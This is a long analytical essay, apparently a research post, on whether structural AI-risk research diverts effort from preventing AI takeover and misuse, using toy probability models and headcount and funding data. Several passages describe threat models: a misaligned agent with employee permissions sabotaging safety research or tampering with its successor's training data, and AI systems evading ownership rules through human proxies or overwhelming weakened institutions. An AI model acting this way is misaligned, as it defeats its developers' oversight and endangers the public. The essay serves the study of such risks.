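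The commenter who gave the 40% estimate also thought that AI-made media could change people's preferences and beliefs slowly enough to weaken their ability to recognise the change. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) raises the possibility that this has already happened, and that public reasoning is now too poor for society to recognise the problem or coordinate a response. The post poses this as a question, and supporting it would require evidence that public reasoning has declined by enough to prevent society from correcting the problem.

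The same commenter argued that even a visible problem can go unsolved, citing climate change, where scientists agree on the danger but governments still do too little, and AI companies that continue dangerous work because they expect a competitor to do it if they don't. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who was sceptical of the paper, replied that the official climate reports seemed to him much less gloomy than the commenter suggested. He also said that when he tried to adopt the commenter's view, it gave him wrong predictions about the present, and he asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard.

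Good advice from AI may not be enough either. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considered an optimistic and a pessimistic argument without settling on either. In the optimistic one, people who don't want a disaster will ask their AI what is coming and what to do about it. In the pessimistic one, an AI that serves people's preferences will also serve their wish to avoid causing trouble or questioning their beliefs, so it adds no wisdom that its users lack.

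Another participant, adapting an argument of Christiano's, said that people who ignore AI advice will lose influence over the future, while those who listen will keep theirs. If only 1% listen, human control over the future falls a hundredfold but doesn't disappear. This is an answer to the worry about total disempowerment, but the other 99% would still lose their influence.

Kulveit describes a recurring kind of reassurance as a shell game. Each specialist trusts that the solution lies in some other domain, usually one they know less well. An economist might count on the state to redistribute income, a political scientist might count on voters to discipline the state, and a student of public opinion might count on well-aligned AI to keep voters informed. If they all do this, nobody works on the problem.

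Davidson considered the economy, culture and the state in turn, so he isn't an obvious case of this. But he argued that people would stay culturally influential if they stayed rich, and a co-author of the paper complained that he had examined the economy in isolation and ignored how losses in one domain cause losses in others. Davidson replied that the paper had not made clear to him why domains that start out working well wouldn't keep one another working well. That is a fair question, because feedback between domains can stabilise a system as easily as wreck it. The answer depends on whether AI makes several domains stop depending on people at about the same time.

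How long people have to respond also matters. One reader of Kulveit's remarks on the shell game liked the argument but objected to the word "gradual" because it suggests decades, while the process might take anywhere from a few months to several years. If the reader is right, there may not be as much time as Google DeepMind's report assumes in its definition of structural risks. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, puts the chance that the current course ends in stable autocracy at more than 50% and describes a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027. That date depends heavily on how fast AI is assumed to displace workers, and the post's author expects to be wrong in some specific ways. The simulation is weak evidence for a deadline, but Davidson has no better evidence that the deadline is far away.

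His position also implies that deferral should end when the process begins. One of the paper's co-authors told him that it has already begun, and gave the race between AI companies as an example. A supporter of deferral could accept this and still want only a few people to monitor the process until it was clearer what to do.

### Whether more research would help

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the clearest argument that alignment is the more tractable problem. He thought that some amount of technical research, possibly a very large amount, would probably be enough to make AI systems safe. But he thought that avoiding a bad long-term political equilibrium might require stable international institutions far stronger than any in history, and that there might be barriers to building them that no amount of research could overcome.

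Garfinkel did not think takeover was the likelier danger, and he said that the more gradual AI progress is, the more important instability and bad equilibria become relative to alignment failures. He still found it plausible that researchers should ultimately focus on scenarios in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, even if these are relatively unlikely, because research can do more about them. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion and wanted more effort to go into working out which problems people can influence. He ranked the problems tentatively and did not claim that structural researchers were taking anything away from alignment research.

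A member of Forethought's team gave a similar answer when asked whether the group would plan against gradual disempowerment. The team member was less convinced of the value of this work than of other work, because people would probably foresee the bad scenarios, the more likely ones seemed strange rather than terrible, and it seemed particularly hard to steer history away from the rest. But the team disagreed, and this member believed that two colleagues were quite worried about such scenarios. A critic replied that foreseeing a social dilemma doesn't resolve it, and that an important, neglected problem can deserve work even if it takes a lot of work to make it tractable.

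Doubts about tractability often come from doubts about planned social change in general. One reader of Kulveit's remarks couldn't think of a large social change that had gone according to plan, and suspected that Karl Marx would not have been happy with the Soviet Union. Another agreed that people overestimate how well they can steer society, but said they can still steer it to some extent. Both points are too general to rank one research project against another. Structural research includes both banning AI systems from owning companies and redesigning capitalism, and the first is a much smaller task than the second.

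One reader made a more practical complaint, that structural threats are vague and other problems are "more shovel-ready". The reader wanted the field to work through detailed examples of what a state or a democracy would look like in five years, as pessimists about alignment had done for their own arguments. The complaint applies to structural research as it stands, and an additional researcher could usefully work through such examples.

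Roger, who made a similar complaint, thought three conditions would block most of the paper's scenarios: AI systems are aligned well enough for their creators to prevent flagrant lying and tampering with measurements; AI systems don't receive strong rights, above all property rights, before they are fully aligned; and there is no global war. He thought it might be better to work on these directly than on something more "systemic", because losing any of them would be catastrophic in many more ways than the paper describes.

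Roger's advice only partly supports the priority premise. Meeting the first condition requires alignment work, but keeping property rights from AI systems and preventing a world war depend on law, incentives and diplomacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of structural risk was a war that nobody wanted. Someone who followed Roger's advice could therefore move from a general theory of disempowerment to a specific structural project without joining an alignment team.

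Critch argued for the opposite allocation in 2020. He held that aligning a single AI system with a single user is not enough to keep humanity safe, and that the AI risk community focused on it too heavily. He argued that research on how many AI systems and many people interact was neglected, which made further work on it more valuable. He also thought some of that research would help governments regulate AI later by giving them specific proposals they could adopt.

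Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, was less convinced. She distinguished progress in AI capability, in "atomic" alignment (one system with one user) and in "social" alignment (all systems with society as a whole). If atomic alignment fails, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If it succeeds but social alignment fails, a small group may hold absolute power. She argued that choosing between the two kinds of alignment research requires knowing how fast each would advance anyway, how difficult each is, whether progress in one has to wait for progress in the other, and how bad life would be for people outside the ruling group. For example, if social alignment becomes easy once atomic alignment is solved, atomic alignment should come first even if few people work on social alignment.

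Another participant asked how technical progress could help if the problem was that one group had gained far more power than the rest, since that group might have no reason to use the new techniques. Kosoy answered that governments would have to enforce wide access to AI by law, much as states claim a monopoly on violence. The value of the research would then depend on politicians being willing to act on it, which is close to Garfinkel's worry.

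Neglect is the best reason to think that an unlikely problem could still deserve the next researcher, but it is a good reason only if early work is productive. In a new field the first few people may find obvious mistakes and easy remedies. But if prevention requires a powerful international institution, going from twenty researchers to forty may change nothing, and the field may be small because capable people looked at it and saw nothing useful to do. Kulveit's explanation is that careers, grants and professional networks in AI safety have grown up around other ways of thinking about risk, and that the subject crosses too many disciplines to make an easy grant proposal. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took it seriously. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish them by counting researchers.

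### From likelihood to marginal value

Davidson's ratio, even if it is right, is a ratio of probabilities, while the priority premise is about marginal values. In a simple model the two are related by

v = p × s × r

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, s is how bad it would be, and r is the fraction of the risk that one more unit of work removes. Likelihood enters only through p. Urgency and tractability affect r, and so does the number of people already at work.

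Suppose that takeover has a probability of 10% and total disempowerment 1%, that they would be equally bad, and that 1,000 people work on takeover and 20 on disempowerment. Suppose also that each doubling of a field removes the same fraction of its risk, so that the next person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. In arbitrary units, the next person then contributes 0.10/1,000 = 0.0001 by working on takeover and 0.01/20 = 0.0005 by working on disempowerment, which is five times as much even though disempowerment is less likely.

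The result can change if Garfinkel is right about tractability. If doubling structural work removes only a tenth as large a fraction of its risk as doubling takeover work does, the next person on disempowerment is worth 0.00005, half as much as the next person on takeover, and the priority premise is true in this example. Probability, neglect and tractability each shift the answer by a factor of ten or more here, so the answer depends on all three.

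80,000 Hours treats the two questions separately in practice. In its profile on extreme power concentration, it rates power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem and says some mechanisms behind power concentration seem decently likely, but it also wants more people to work on gradual disempowerment.

Severity, s, depends partly on a person's values. In Davidson's slow scenario people don't die, but the universe's resources go to purposes that no human cares about. Someone concerned mainly with the very long-term future could consider this nearly as bad as extinction.

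The dangers also come in sequence, which the simple model ignores. If t is the probability of a takeover and g is the probability of gradual disempowerment if there is no takeover first, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − t)(1 − g). With t at 20% and g at 50%, that chance is 40%. Lowering t by one percentage point raises it to 40.5%, and lowering g by one point raises it to 40.8%. Work on each danger is worth more when people are likely to survive the other. Anyone who thinks takeover is nearly certain therefore has reason to neglect disempowerment, and anyone who shares Mowshowitz's view of the baseline should value preventing takeover less than its probability alone suggests.

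The model doesn't include how much work it takes to lower either probability by a point, and this is where the evidence is thinnest. A funder who believed Garfinkel on tractability and Davidson on timing would have good reason to prefer alignment for now, while one who believed Critch on neglect and Duvenaud on visible harm arriving late would have good reason to fund structural work first. For misuse, funders would have to make their own estimates. Even a funder who accepts the priority premise needs to know the spillover and the displacement rate to tell whether structural work does net harm.

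## Whether structural work helps or hinders the prevention of takeover and misuse

One reply to the diversion objection is that structural research is partly research on takeover. A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues told Roger on LessWrong that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking that it increases takeover risk, as races between AI developers do, but more generally. He admitted that the paper hardly develops the connection and warned that his co-authors might not agree with everything he said.

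The spillover term k can be positive in this way only if structural conditions affect the chance of takeover or misuse and research can change those conditions. Examples of such conditions are how fiercely firms compete and how much of an army is run by AI.

### Competition, dependence and weak institutions

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI could make existential catastrophes more likely even if nobody ever built a system with general human-level abilities. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not be an existential danger in itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers, for example, might not end civilisation but could push governments to develop or use weapons that would.

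They drew a diagram that traces the effects of present-day AI on states, companies and social media, and then to dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. In the diagram, tension between states contributes to five of the six dangers, so they guessed that it most deserved further study. The diagram has no numbers, and they called such deductions from it speculative at best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims more broadly that "risk amplifiers" make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. Such claims are easier to assess one mechanism at a time.

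Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe an arms race, between states or companies, in which developers skip safety precautions to build more capable systems. If this is still happening when one of them builds a system with general human-level abilities, the result could be catastrophic. An arms race could also make international agreements harder to reach and draw money and attention away from other existential risks. This is also a diversion argument, but here the cause is rivalry between states rather than structural research.

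In the LessWrong discussion, the participant Greenblatt was answering described how this pressure could affect even a company with an obedient AI. The AI tells its owners that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor would let them beat their rivals. The owners accept. If they took this gamble ten times and the risks were independent, they would have about a 35% chance of never building a misaligned system. The participant also expected reliable checks to remain very expensive, so companies that skipped them would win. In this example, structural pressure produces the kind of system that takeover researchers worry about.

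Commercial pressure can encourage caution as well as carelessness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that races encourage reckless development, but note that a company also risks bad publicity, stricter regulation and lawsuits if people misuse its AI.

Dependence on AI could lower the takeover threshold, meaning the capability and resources an AI system would need to overcome society's resistance. A system that tried to seize a country today would need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate or stay out of the way. Automating the police and the army would remove much of that need. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI surveillance might be able to stop unrest before it became a threat. A misaligned system that gained control of these automated forces and surveillance tools would meet little resistance.

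AI companies may come to depend on AI before states do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers what could happen if companies hand parts of their AI research to AI agents. Developers have no clear method for making models reliably pursue intended goals, and current tests are increasingly unreliable for telling a misaligned agent from an aligned one. A company might therefore give a misaligned agent an employee's permissions. The agent could slow or subvert research on misalignment, or tamper with the next model's training data so that its successor is misaligned too. The paper calls this a "misalignment cycle".

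War could have a similar effect on armed forces. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that a military under threat values speed, scale and autonomy more, so it may give AI systems access to sensitive data, the ability to issue commands, and more freedom to act without human approval. All of these would help a misaligned system. As a counterargument, the paper says that greater access doesn't always mean greater danger, because some AI systems might use it to calm a conflict or audit the decisions of rogue systems.

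The counterargument applies to dependence more generally, because automation strengthens defenders as well as attackers. The co-author who replied to Roger was interested in "AI police". Much depends on whether the defending systems would fail at the same time as the attacking ones. If a country's banks, police and power grid all ran on copies of one model, a single hidden flaw could turn all of them against the country at once. With independently developed systems and people still in some key posts, the country might be harder to seize than it is today.

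Weak institutions would make it harder to respond once an attack had begun. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss pandemics, where a government needs enough public trust for people to accept quarantine, masks and vaccines. During COVID-19, misinformation and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely, much of it on social media. The same distrust would hamper the response to a virus engineered with help from AI. Before an attack, political polarisation could make legislators less willing to compromise on preventive laws. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also note, citing Ord, that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant.

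Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such weaknesses could add up to an existential catastrophe without any superintelligent AI. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which very advanced AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and synthetic media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and AI surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger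 wars.

If people launched that cyberattack, it was catastrophic misuse, and the earlier decay determined whether the world could recover from it. Work that made power grids or public trust more resilient would then reduce the harm from misuse as well as structural risk. But the scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't establish how likely any of the steps are. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she cites the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic only partly supports her, since the world economy recovered.

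*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep improving AI, because continental blackouts and a market crash would cut off the electricity and investment that AI development needs.

Damage can also lead people to strengthen their defences. In another LessWrong discussion, about threats that weaken a society's ability to respond to them, one commenter recalled that people didn't take airport security seriously before the September 11 attacks in 2001, and that the American government then overreacted. The commenter worried less about slow decay than about a sudden threat that did all its damage in a day.

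### How much a lower threshold matters

A simple invented model shows why it matters whether the threat is sudden and overwhelming. Suppose a misaligned AI tries to take over, and succeeds if its strength, C, exceeds a threshold, T. Nobody knows in advance how strong the AI will be, so let C be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. T starts at 2 and falls to 1.5 as society grows more dependent on AI or its institutions weaken.

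| Mean of C | Chance of success at T = 2 | Chance of success at T = 1.5 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

If the mean is 0, the lower threshold nearly triples the AI's chance of success, from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the mean is 4, the AI usually wins whatever society does, and the lower threshold raises its chance only from 97.7% to 99.4%. The threshold matters most when the two sides are evenly matched.

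Anyone who expects a sudden, overwhelming jump in AI capability therefore has reason to reject much of the co-author's reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach the same conclusion without a model. They argue that once developers have released a sufficiently powerful system that aims to disempower humanity, society will by assumption be unable to constrain it, so social arrangements will have little influence on the outcome. But they consider the social context crucial if the takeover happens gradually.

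Few people can be sure which of these worlds they are in. Someone who gives equal odds to means of 0 and 4 should expect the lower threshold to add about 3 percentage points to the AI's chance of success. Someone who gives 90% odds to a mean of 8 and 10% to a mean of 0 should expect it to add about 0.4 points.

The model takes for granted that a misaligned system exists and tries to take over. Let m be the probability that this happens. The overall chance of takeover is then

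m × P(C > T)

Competition that cuts safety effort raises m and need not change T. With a threshold of 2, a race that raises m from 20% to 25% adds 4.9 percentage points to the chance of takeover if the mean is 4, but only 0.1 if the mean is 0. Someone who expects a sudden jump should therefore care less about keeping the threshold high and more about slowing races. They should also worry about the misalignment cycle, which affects whether the system that makes the jump is misaligned. But alignment research also lowers m, and more directly than most structural work does.

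The threshold matters for misuse under a wider range of assumptions. A terrorist with a capable AI model may still have to obtain materials, avoid the police and get past other defences, so an attacker is less likely to be overwhelmingly strong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misuse depends more on social context than a sudden takeover does. That context includes people's motives, who has access to AI, what other resources they have and who is watching them.

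There may also be many attackers. If 20 groups each make one independent attempt with a 2.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 37%. If each attempt has a 6.7% chance, the chance of at least one success rises to about 75%.

### Changing the conditions

Even if structural conditions matter a great deal, structural research could have no spillover, because it might not change them. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of producing a workable proposal, governments adopt one in ten workable proposals, and half of the adopted proposals keep T at 2 when it would otherwise have fallen to 1.5. The project then has a 1% chance of preventing the fall. With a mean of 0, this lowers the expected success rate of a takeover attempt by 0.044 percentage points, a hundredth of the 4.4-point reduction if the project were certain to prevent the fall. An alignment technique also has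 to work and be adopted before it does any good, but sometimes only a few companies need to agree to use it.

Greenblatt found it at least somewhat plausible that too little coordination would lead to a race to hand power to AI. The race might end with misaligned AI systems seeking power, people seizing it, the use of weapons of mass destruction, or industrial growth fast enough to ruin the environment. But he said that these were not the threats the paper described, and that the measures it discussed mostly wouldn't help against them.

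Kulveit and colleagues present their remedies as ways to keep people relevant and influential in societies that no longer depend on them, not as ways to stop misaligned systems from escaping control. But a remedy can help with a problem it wasn't meant to solve, so each proposal is worth checking individually.

A tax on AI revenue would do little to stop a takeover or an engineered virus. Measures of human influence would show how dependent society had become on AI, but Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. Misaligned AI delegates could even make takeover easier, because people would already have authorised them to act on their behalf.

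Rules that require human oversight of key decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets look more useful. Under such rules, a misaligned system would have fewer resources to start with and more people to get past. Requiring AI outputs in law and government to be understandable to people could also make sabotage easier to notice.

Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would hold. An AI system barred from owning assets could get a human to hold them on its behalf. Overseers who know that the AI makes better decisions than they do, and that they could lose their jobs for slowing it down, may approve whatever it proposes. Countries that enforce the rules would come under pressure from competitors that don't. He adds that all these problems would arise even without a true superintelligence, and that people might not be able to enforce any rules against one. But rules that some systems evade could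 still hinder others. For example, requiring banks to check who really controls an account could make it harder for an AI system to accumulate money unnoticed.

Greenblatt's "mostly" is therefore a fair judgment of the paper's list, but structural research can include other measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked for "uniform improvements", meaning social changes that lower the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other. Their candidates include easing competitive races, slowing particularly dangerous kinds of AI development, making companies legally liable for harm, and requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release. They also suggest requiring developers to submit "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think social measures seldom reduce one risk while raising the other, and that this is a reason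 to give such measures more weight relative to narrow technical ones. They argue for these effects but don't measure them, and they stress that the social context of future AI is hard to predict.

It is also unclear how much credit structural research should get for such measures, because researchers who work on takeover or misuse can propose outside assessments and safety cases too. If they would have done so anyway, structural researchers add little by proposing them. Structural researchers would add more by explaining why companies evade assessments, or by designing an agreement that rival states would keep.

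Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion about weakened responses suggested that if the outcome depends mainly on what roughly five world leaders do, the most useful work is on communication between them, agreements that don't require trust, and better decision-making within governments. The commenter wanted people who study systemic risk to show in detail where this picture is wrong, which of the processes it leaves out are most dangerous, and how to intervene in them.

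### Remedies that conflict

Structural work can also increase the risk of takeover or misuse, which would make k negative. Measures against power concentration are the clearest example. Spreading access to the most capable AI might keep one company or government from controlling it, but could also give access to people who would use it to build weapons. Restricting the most capable AI to a few closely guarded projects might reduce misuse and reckless development, but would give extraordinary power to the people who run those projects.

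Mowshowitz argues that people who focus on avoiding one of these dangers often end up facing another. Those who fear centralised power, or victory by the wrong person or country, tend to put that fear above all others. They assume that somebody will be able to make AI obey, and they propose remedies that could worsen misalignment or gradual disempowerment. He thinks society has to solve these problems together, which is much harder than solving any one of them. He sees far less conflict between reducing existential risk and reducing AI's everyday harms, apart from competition for limited budgets and some short-term fixes that wouldn't work on more capable systems.

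Spreading access might not even reduce structural risk overall. Mowshowitz describes a world in which AI systems are aligned with their users and widely available. In that world, competition forces users to give up control, which over time undoes what alignment achieved. Wide access could therefore limit power concentration but speed up gradual disempowerment.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a "strong bet" that most measures against power concentration do net harm by spreading technologies that can be used as weapons and that nobody can adequately defend against. The commenter also asked why such work should be a priority when companies, governments and universities were already spreading the technology as fast as they could. The bet seems too sweeping, because a law that required several officials to approve any order to a robot army would make a coup harder without spreading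 any dangerous capability.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for centralised control, similar to the arrangements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The two approaches are compatible because she wants to distribute the monitoring, not the AI systems themselves. But an international body that could halt AI development would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

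How badly remedies conflict depends on the policy and often on its details, as three examples show.

| Policy | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of computing power | Lower | Lower | Higher or lower, depending on who controls the system |
| Open model weights | Probably higher, with some benefit to safety research | Higher, though less concentrated power could offset some of it | Lower, but less so if few people can afford to run the models |
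| Independent audits | Lower if the tests can detect misalignment | Lower | Probably lower if the auditors are independent |

Training the most capable AI models requires large numbers of specialised chips, so governments can learn a lot by monitoring who uses them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also list know-your-customer rules as a possible uniform improvement. These rules could require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, which might expose criminals preparing a cyberattack or a misaligned system renting computers to run copies of itself. Monitoring could also help rival states verify an agreement to slow AI development.

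The effect on power concentration depends on who sees the records and what they can do with them. If several countries shared the records, an AI project would be harder to hide. If one government held them and could also cut off anyone's access to chips, it could cripple its opponents.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer has published them, it can't take them back or stop people from removing the model's safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that publishing the weights of powerful models makes aligned deployment harder to ensure and gives more people the chance to misuse them. But for now it helps safety researchers, especially independent ones with little money. It also keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few actors, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider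 concentrated power a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. They are uncertain about the overall effect.

Open weights may also do less to prevent concentration of power than their supporters hope. One forum author argued that publishing a model's weights only shifts dominance from its developer to whoever has the most computing power.

Independent audits conflict least with other aims. Outside experts with full access to a model could check whether it deceives its overseers, gives useful help to someone building a weapon, or contains hidden instructions that would let its owners seize power. They can do this without making the model available to anyone else.

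The main weakness of audits is that auditors may miss the problem. If current tests increasingly struggle to identify misaligned agents, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* contends, a model that passes may give its developers false confidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also worry about the growing influence of industry money on AI researchers, and want enough researchers to remain independent of it. Audits could slightly increase power concentration if only the largest companies could afford them.

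Work on preventing takeover can have harmful side effects too. The co-author who replied to Roger mentioned a proposal by Greenblatt and a colleague to pay AI systems for revealing that they are misaligned. He thought this made sense in an individual case but wondered what would happen if developers did it often. AI systems might accumulate resources of their own, which structural researchers are trying to prevent.

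Alignment research may also increase misuse risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be dictator can use an AI system to carry out a plan only if it reliably does what its operator wants, so techniques that make AI more controllable also make it more useful to such a person. Their example is corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, which means that people can correct a system after building it. People who gain control of a corrigible system can also redirect it towards a catastrophe.

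They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative. They favour more work on governance, methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

A critic who subtracts harmful side effects from the value of structural work therefore has to do the same for alignment research. In the earlier example, a unit of concrete-risk work was worth 10 and a unit of structural work 1. If the concrete-risk work was alignment research that lowered takeover risk by 10 but raised misuse risk by 3, it would be worth 7. If structural work had no spillover, the break-even displacement rate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.14.

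## Evidence from researchers and money

Displacement is easier to look for than spillover, because jobs and grants leave records. These show roughly how large each field is, how fast it has grown and who funds it. But most of them sort work by employer or funder and contain little information about which danger the work addresses.

### How many people work on each danger

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* (2026) provides the most useful recent figures. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control ("control" means safeguards that prevent disaster if an AI system turns out to be misaligned). For many other risks, including people using AI to concentrate power, the number is in the tens.

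The figure of 1,000 is broader than its label. 80,000 Hours takes it from a 2025 count that found about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and 500 people in non-technical work. The second group includes regulators, policy analysts and campaigners, with 50 people counted at the European AI Office. The count also includes Forethought, the group that led the gradual disempowerment paper, and Formation Research, which studies how AI could lock power structures in place. These three have about 15 people in total, so the 1,000 already includes some of the "tens".

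The count is also rough. Its author searched for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many people at each one worked on it. Readers pointed out that the count omits people who do similar work without calling it AI safety, as well as many Chinese institutes. One said his laboratory had about 18 relevant staff, not the 10 counted. Another thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted at his university centre worked on relevant topics.

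Work on misuse is harder to count because research on making models resist manipulation helps against both misuse and misalignment, and many of the people who would stop an engineered virus are in biosecurity, outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours compares spending, and its deliberately high estimates are about $1 billion for AI alignment and control and $10 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics. But it thinks probably less than $100 million goes to the measures that look most effective against the worst pandemics, and only some of those measures involve AI.

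80,000 Hours doesn't separate concrete from structural risks in its own list of problems. In mid-2026, it listed both gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse as "emerging priorities", while its "core problems" included power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Someone who chose gradual disempowerment over AI misuse would therefore be choosing between problems in the same tier.

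The 2025 count follows a similar 2022 estimate by the same author, of 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. On these figures, the number of technical researchers doubled in three years, while their share of the total fell from 75% to about 55%. As in the earlier example, the falling share is not evidence of displacement. Much of the non-technical work also concerns takeover and misuse.

A model fitted to the 2022 data predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, but the new count was 620. This is weak evidence against heavy displacement, because the success of ChatGPT may have attracted people to the field, and the number might have been higher still without structural research. The newer count also included organisations that the older one had missed.

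### Which side power concentration falls on

In its profile on extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours reported knowing of "a few dozen people" working on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full time. One researcher in the field estimated that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time. The 80,000 Hours profile on gradual disempowerment gives no headcount.

The share of researchers working on structural risk can depend more on how power concentration is classified than on how many people change fields. Suppose that 40 people work on power concentration, 20 on gradual disempowerment and 1,000 on concrete risks. If power concentration counts as structural, structural researchers make up 60 of the 1,060, or 5.7%. If it counts as misuse, because coups are deliberate, structural researchers make up 20 of the 1,060, or 1.9%, which is two-thirds lower even though nobody has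 changed jobs.

Funders' programmes include both kinds of work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, listed twelve priority areas. One was detecting "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves one person or group. The suggested methods include checking a model's weights against an independent registry and keeping auditable logs of its training data. These methods would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successor. Another area, political economy, is structural and covers falling wages and governments whose revenue no longer depends on their citizens.

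The Future of Life Institute's grant programme *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. One grant went to the Center for AI Safety to solicit research on safeguards that users can't easily remove from models with published weights. That research aims to prevent misuse, which is a concrete risk, so a critic who counted the whole $4 million as diverted from concrete risks would overstate the diversion.

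### The largest loss the numbers allow

Even without knowing what anyone would otherwise have done, one can limit how many people structural research could have taken. Let C be the number of people now working on concrete risks and S the number working on structural risk. If every structural researcher would otherwise have worked on takeover or misuse, the concrete-risk field would have had C + S people, and the share it has lost is

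S / (C + S)

If C is 1,000 and S is 100, the most that "tens" could reasonably mean, the loss is 100/1,100, or about 9%. This estimate favors the objection because it counts part-time researchers as full-time and leaves biosecurity specialists out of C.

The result depends on where one draws the lines.

| Structural researchers (S) | Concrete-risk researchers (C) | Largest share lost |
|---|---|---|
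| 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 600 (technical only) | 14.3% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 16.7% |

The third row leaves out everyone who works on laws or company policies against takeover and misuse. The fourth is based on the assumption that 100 people work on power concentration and another 100 on gradual disempowerment, although Forethought works on both.

The calculation holds only if each structural researcher takes at most one person away from work on concrete risks. The loss could be larger if structural researchers also used up the time of scarce supervisors or persuaded others to leave alignment. The calculation also gives an upper limit only for the loss so far. If 500 people worked on structural risks and 1,000 on concrete risks, the concrete-risk field could have lost up to a third of its potential staff.

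### What structural researchers would otherwise do

The true loss depends on what people would otherwise work on. 80,000 Hours advises people who already have a skill to look for a way to apply it to an important problem, and says it wouldn't make sense for a great economist to drop everything and become a biologist. An economist who takes this advice and studies how AI affects wages probably gives up other work in economics, so the displacement rate for that person is close to zero.

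However, people sometimes make large career changes. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance or take a master's degree after studying mathematics. After 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers in the field, he later led a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. His career shows that people from outside alignment can join the field, so its pool of researchers isn't fixed. But it also shows that a person's training is a poor guide to what they might have done, so an economist with strong mathematics could have become an alignment researcher too.

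Generalists may be the easiest to divert. 80,000 Hours says biosecurity most needs people who can build organisations and engineer things, for example to distribute cheaper protective equipment. It says the field also needs people in government and policy. A capable manager or lawyer could work in biosecurity, help run an AI evaluation group, or join an institute that studies power concentration. The displacement rate for such a person could be close to 1, even if they have never trained a model or worked in a laboratory.

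Only some of the grants seem to have gone to people who could have worked on alignment. The Future of Life Institute funded newsrooms that investigate AI companies' political influence, and specialists working out how regulators should weigh national security in antitrust cases. Few of these people would otherwise have been testing models for deception. But it also funded Mila, a machine-learning institute, to simulate social settings and test defences against AI-powered manipulation. Some of the people on that project could probably have worked on alignment.

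Longview Philanthropy offered career funding as well as project grants. It would pay to release academics from teaching, which would make it easier for political scientists and lawyers to contribute from their existing posts. It also offered transition stipends, which an alignment researcher could use to change fields.

80,000 Hours, the field's best-known careers adviser, thinks most people should keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, because work on it is so new and badly executed plans could backfire. It gives this advice particularly to people at AI companies and in AI safety, who can follow it without leaving their jobs. It makes an exception for people who are well placed to work on the problem, some of whom may be doing valuable alignment work.

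Few moves between the two fields are documented. The researcher who put the full-time headcount at a dozen has a mostly technical background and published a guide to help other technical people contribute. Alignment work draws on the same pool of people, but this doesn't show that anybody left an alignment team. Among funders, Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Both organisations fund AI safety, so his move is weak evidence about diversion.

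### Where the money comes from

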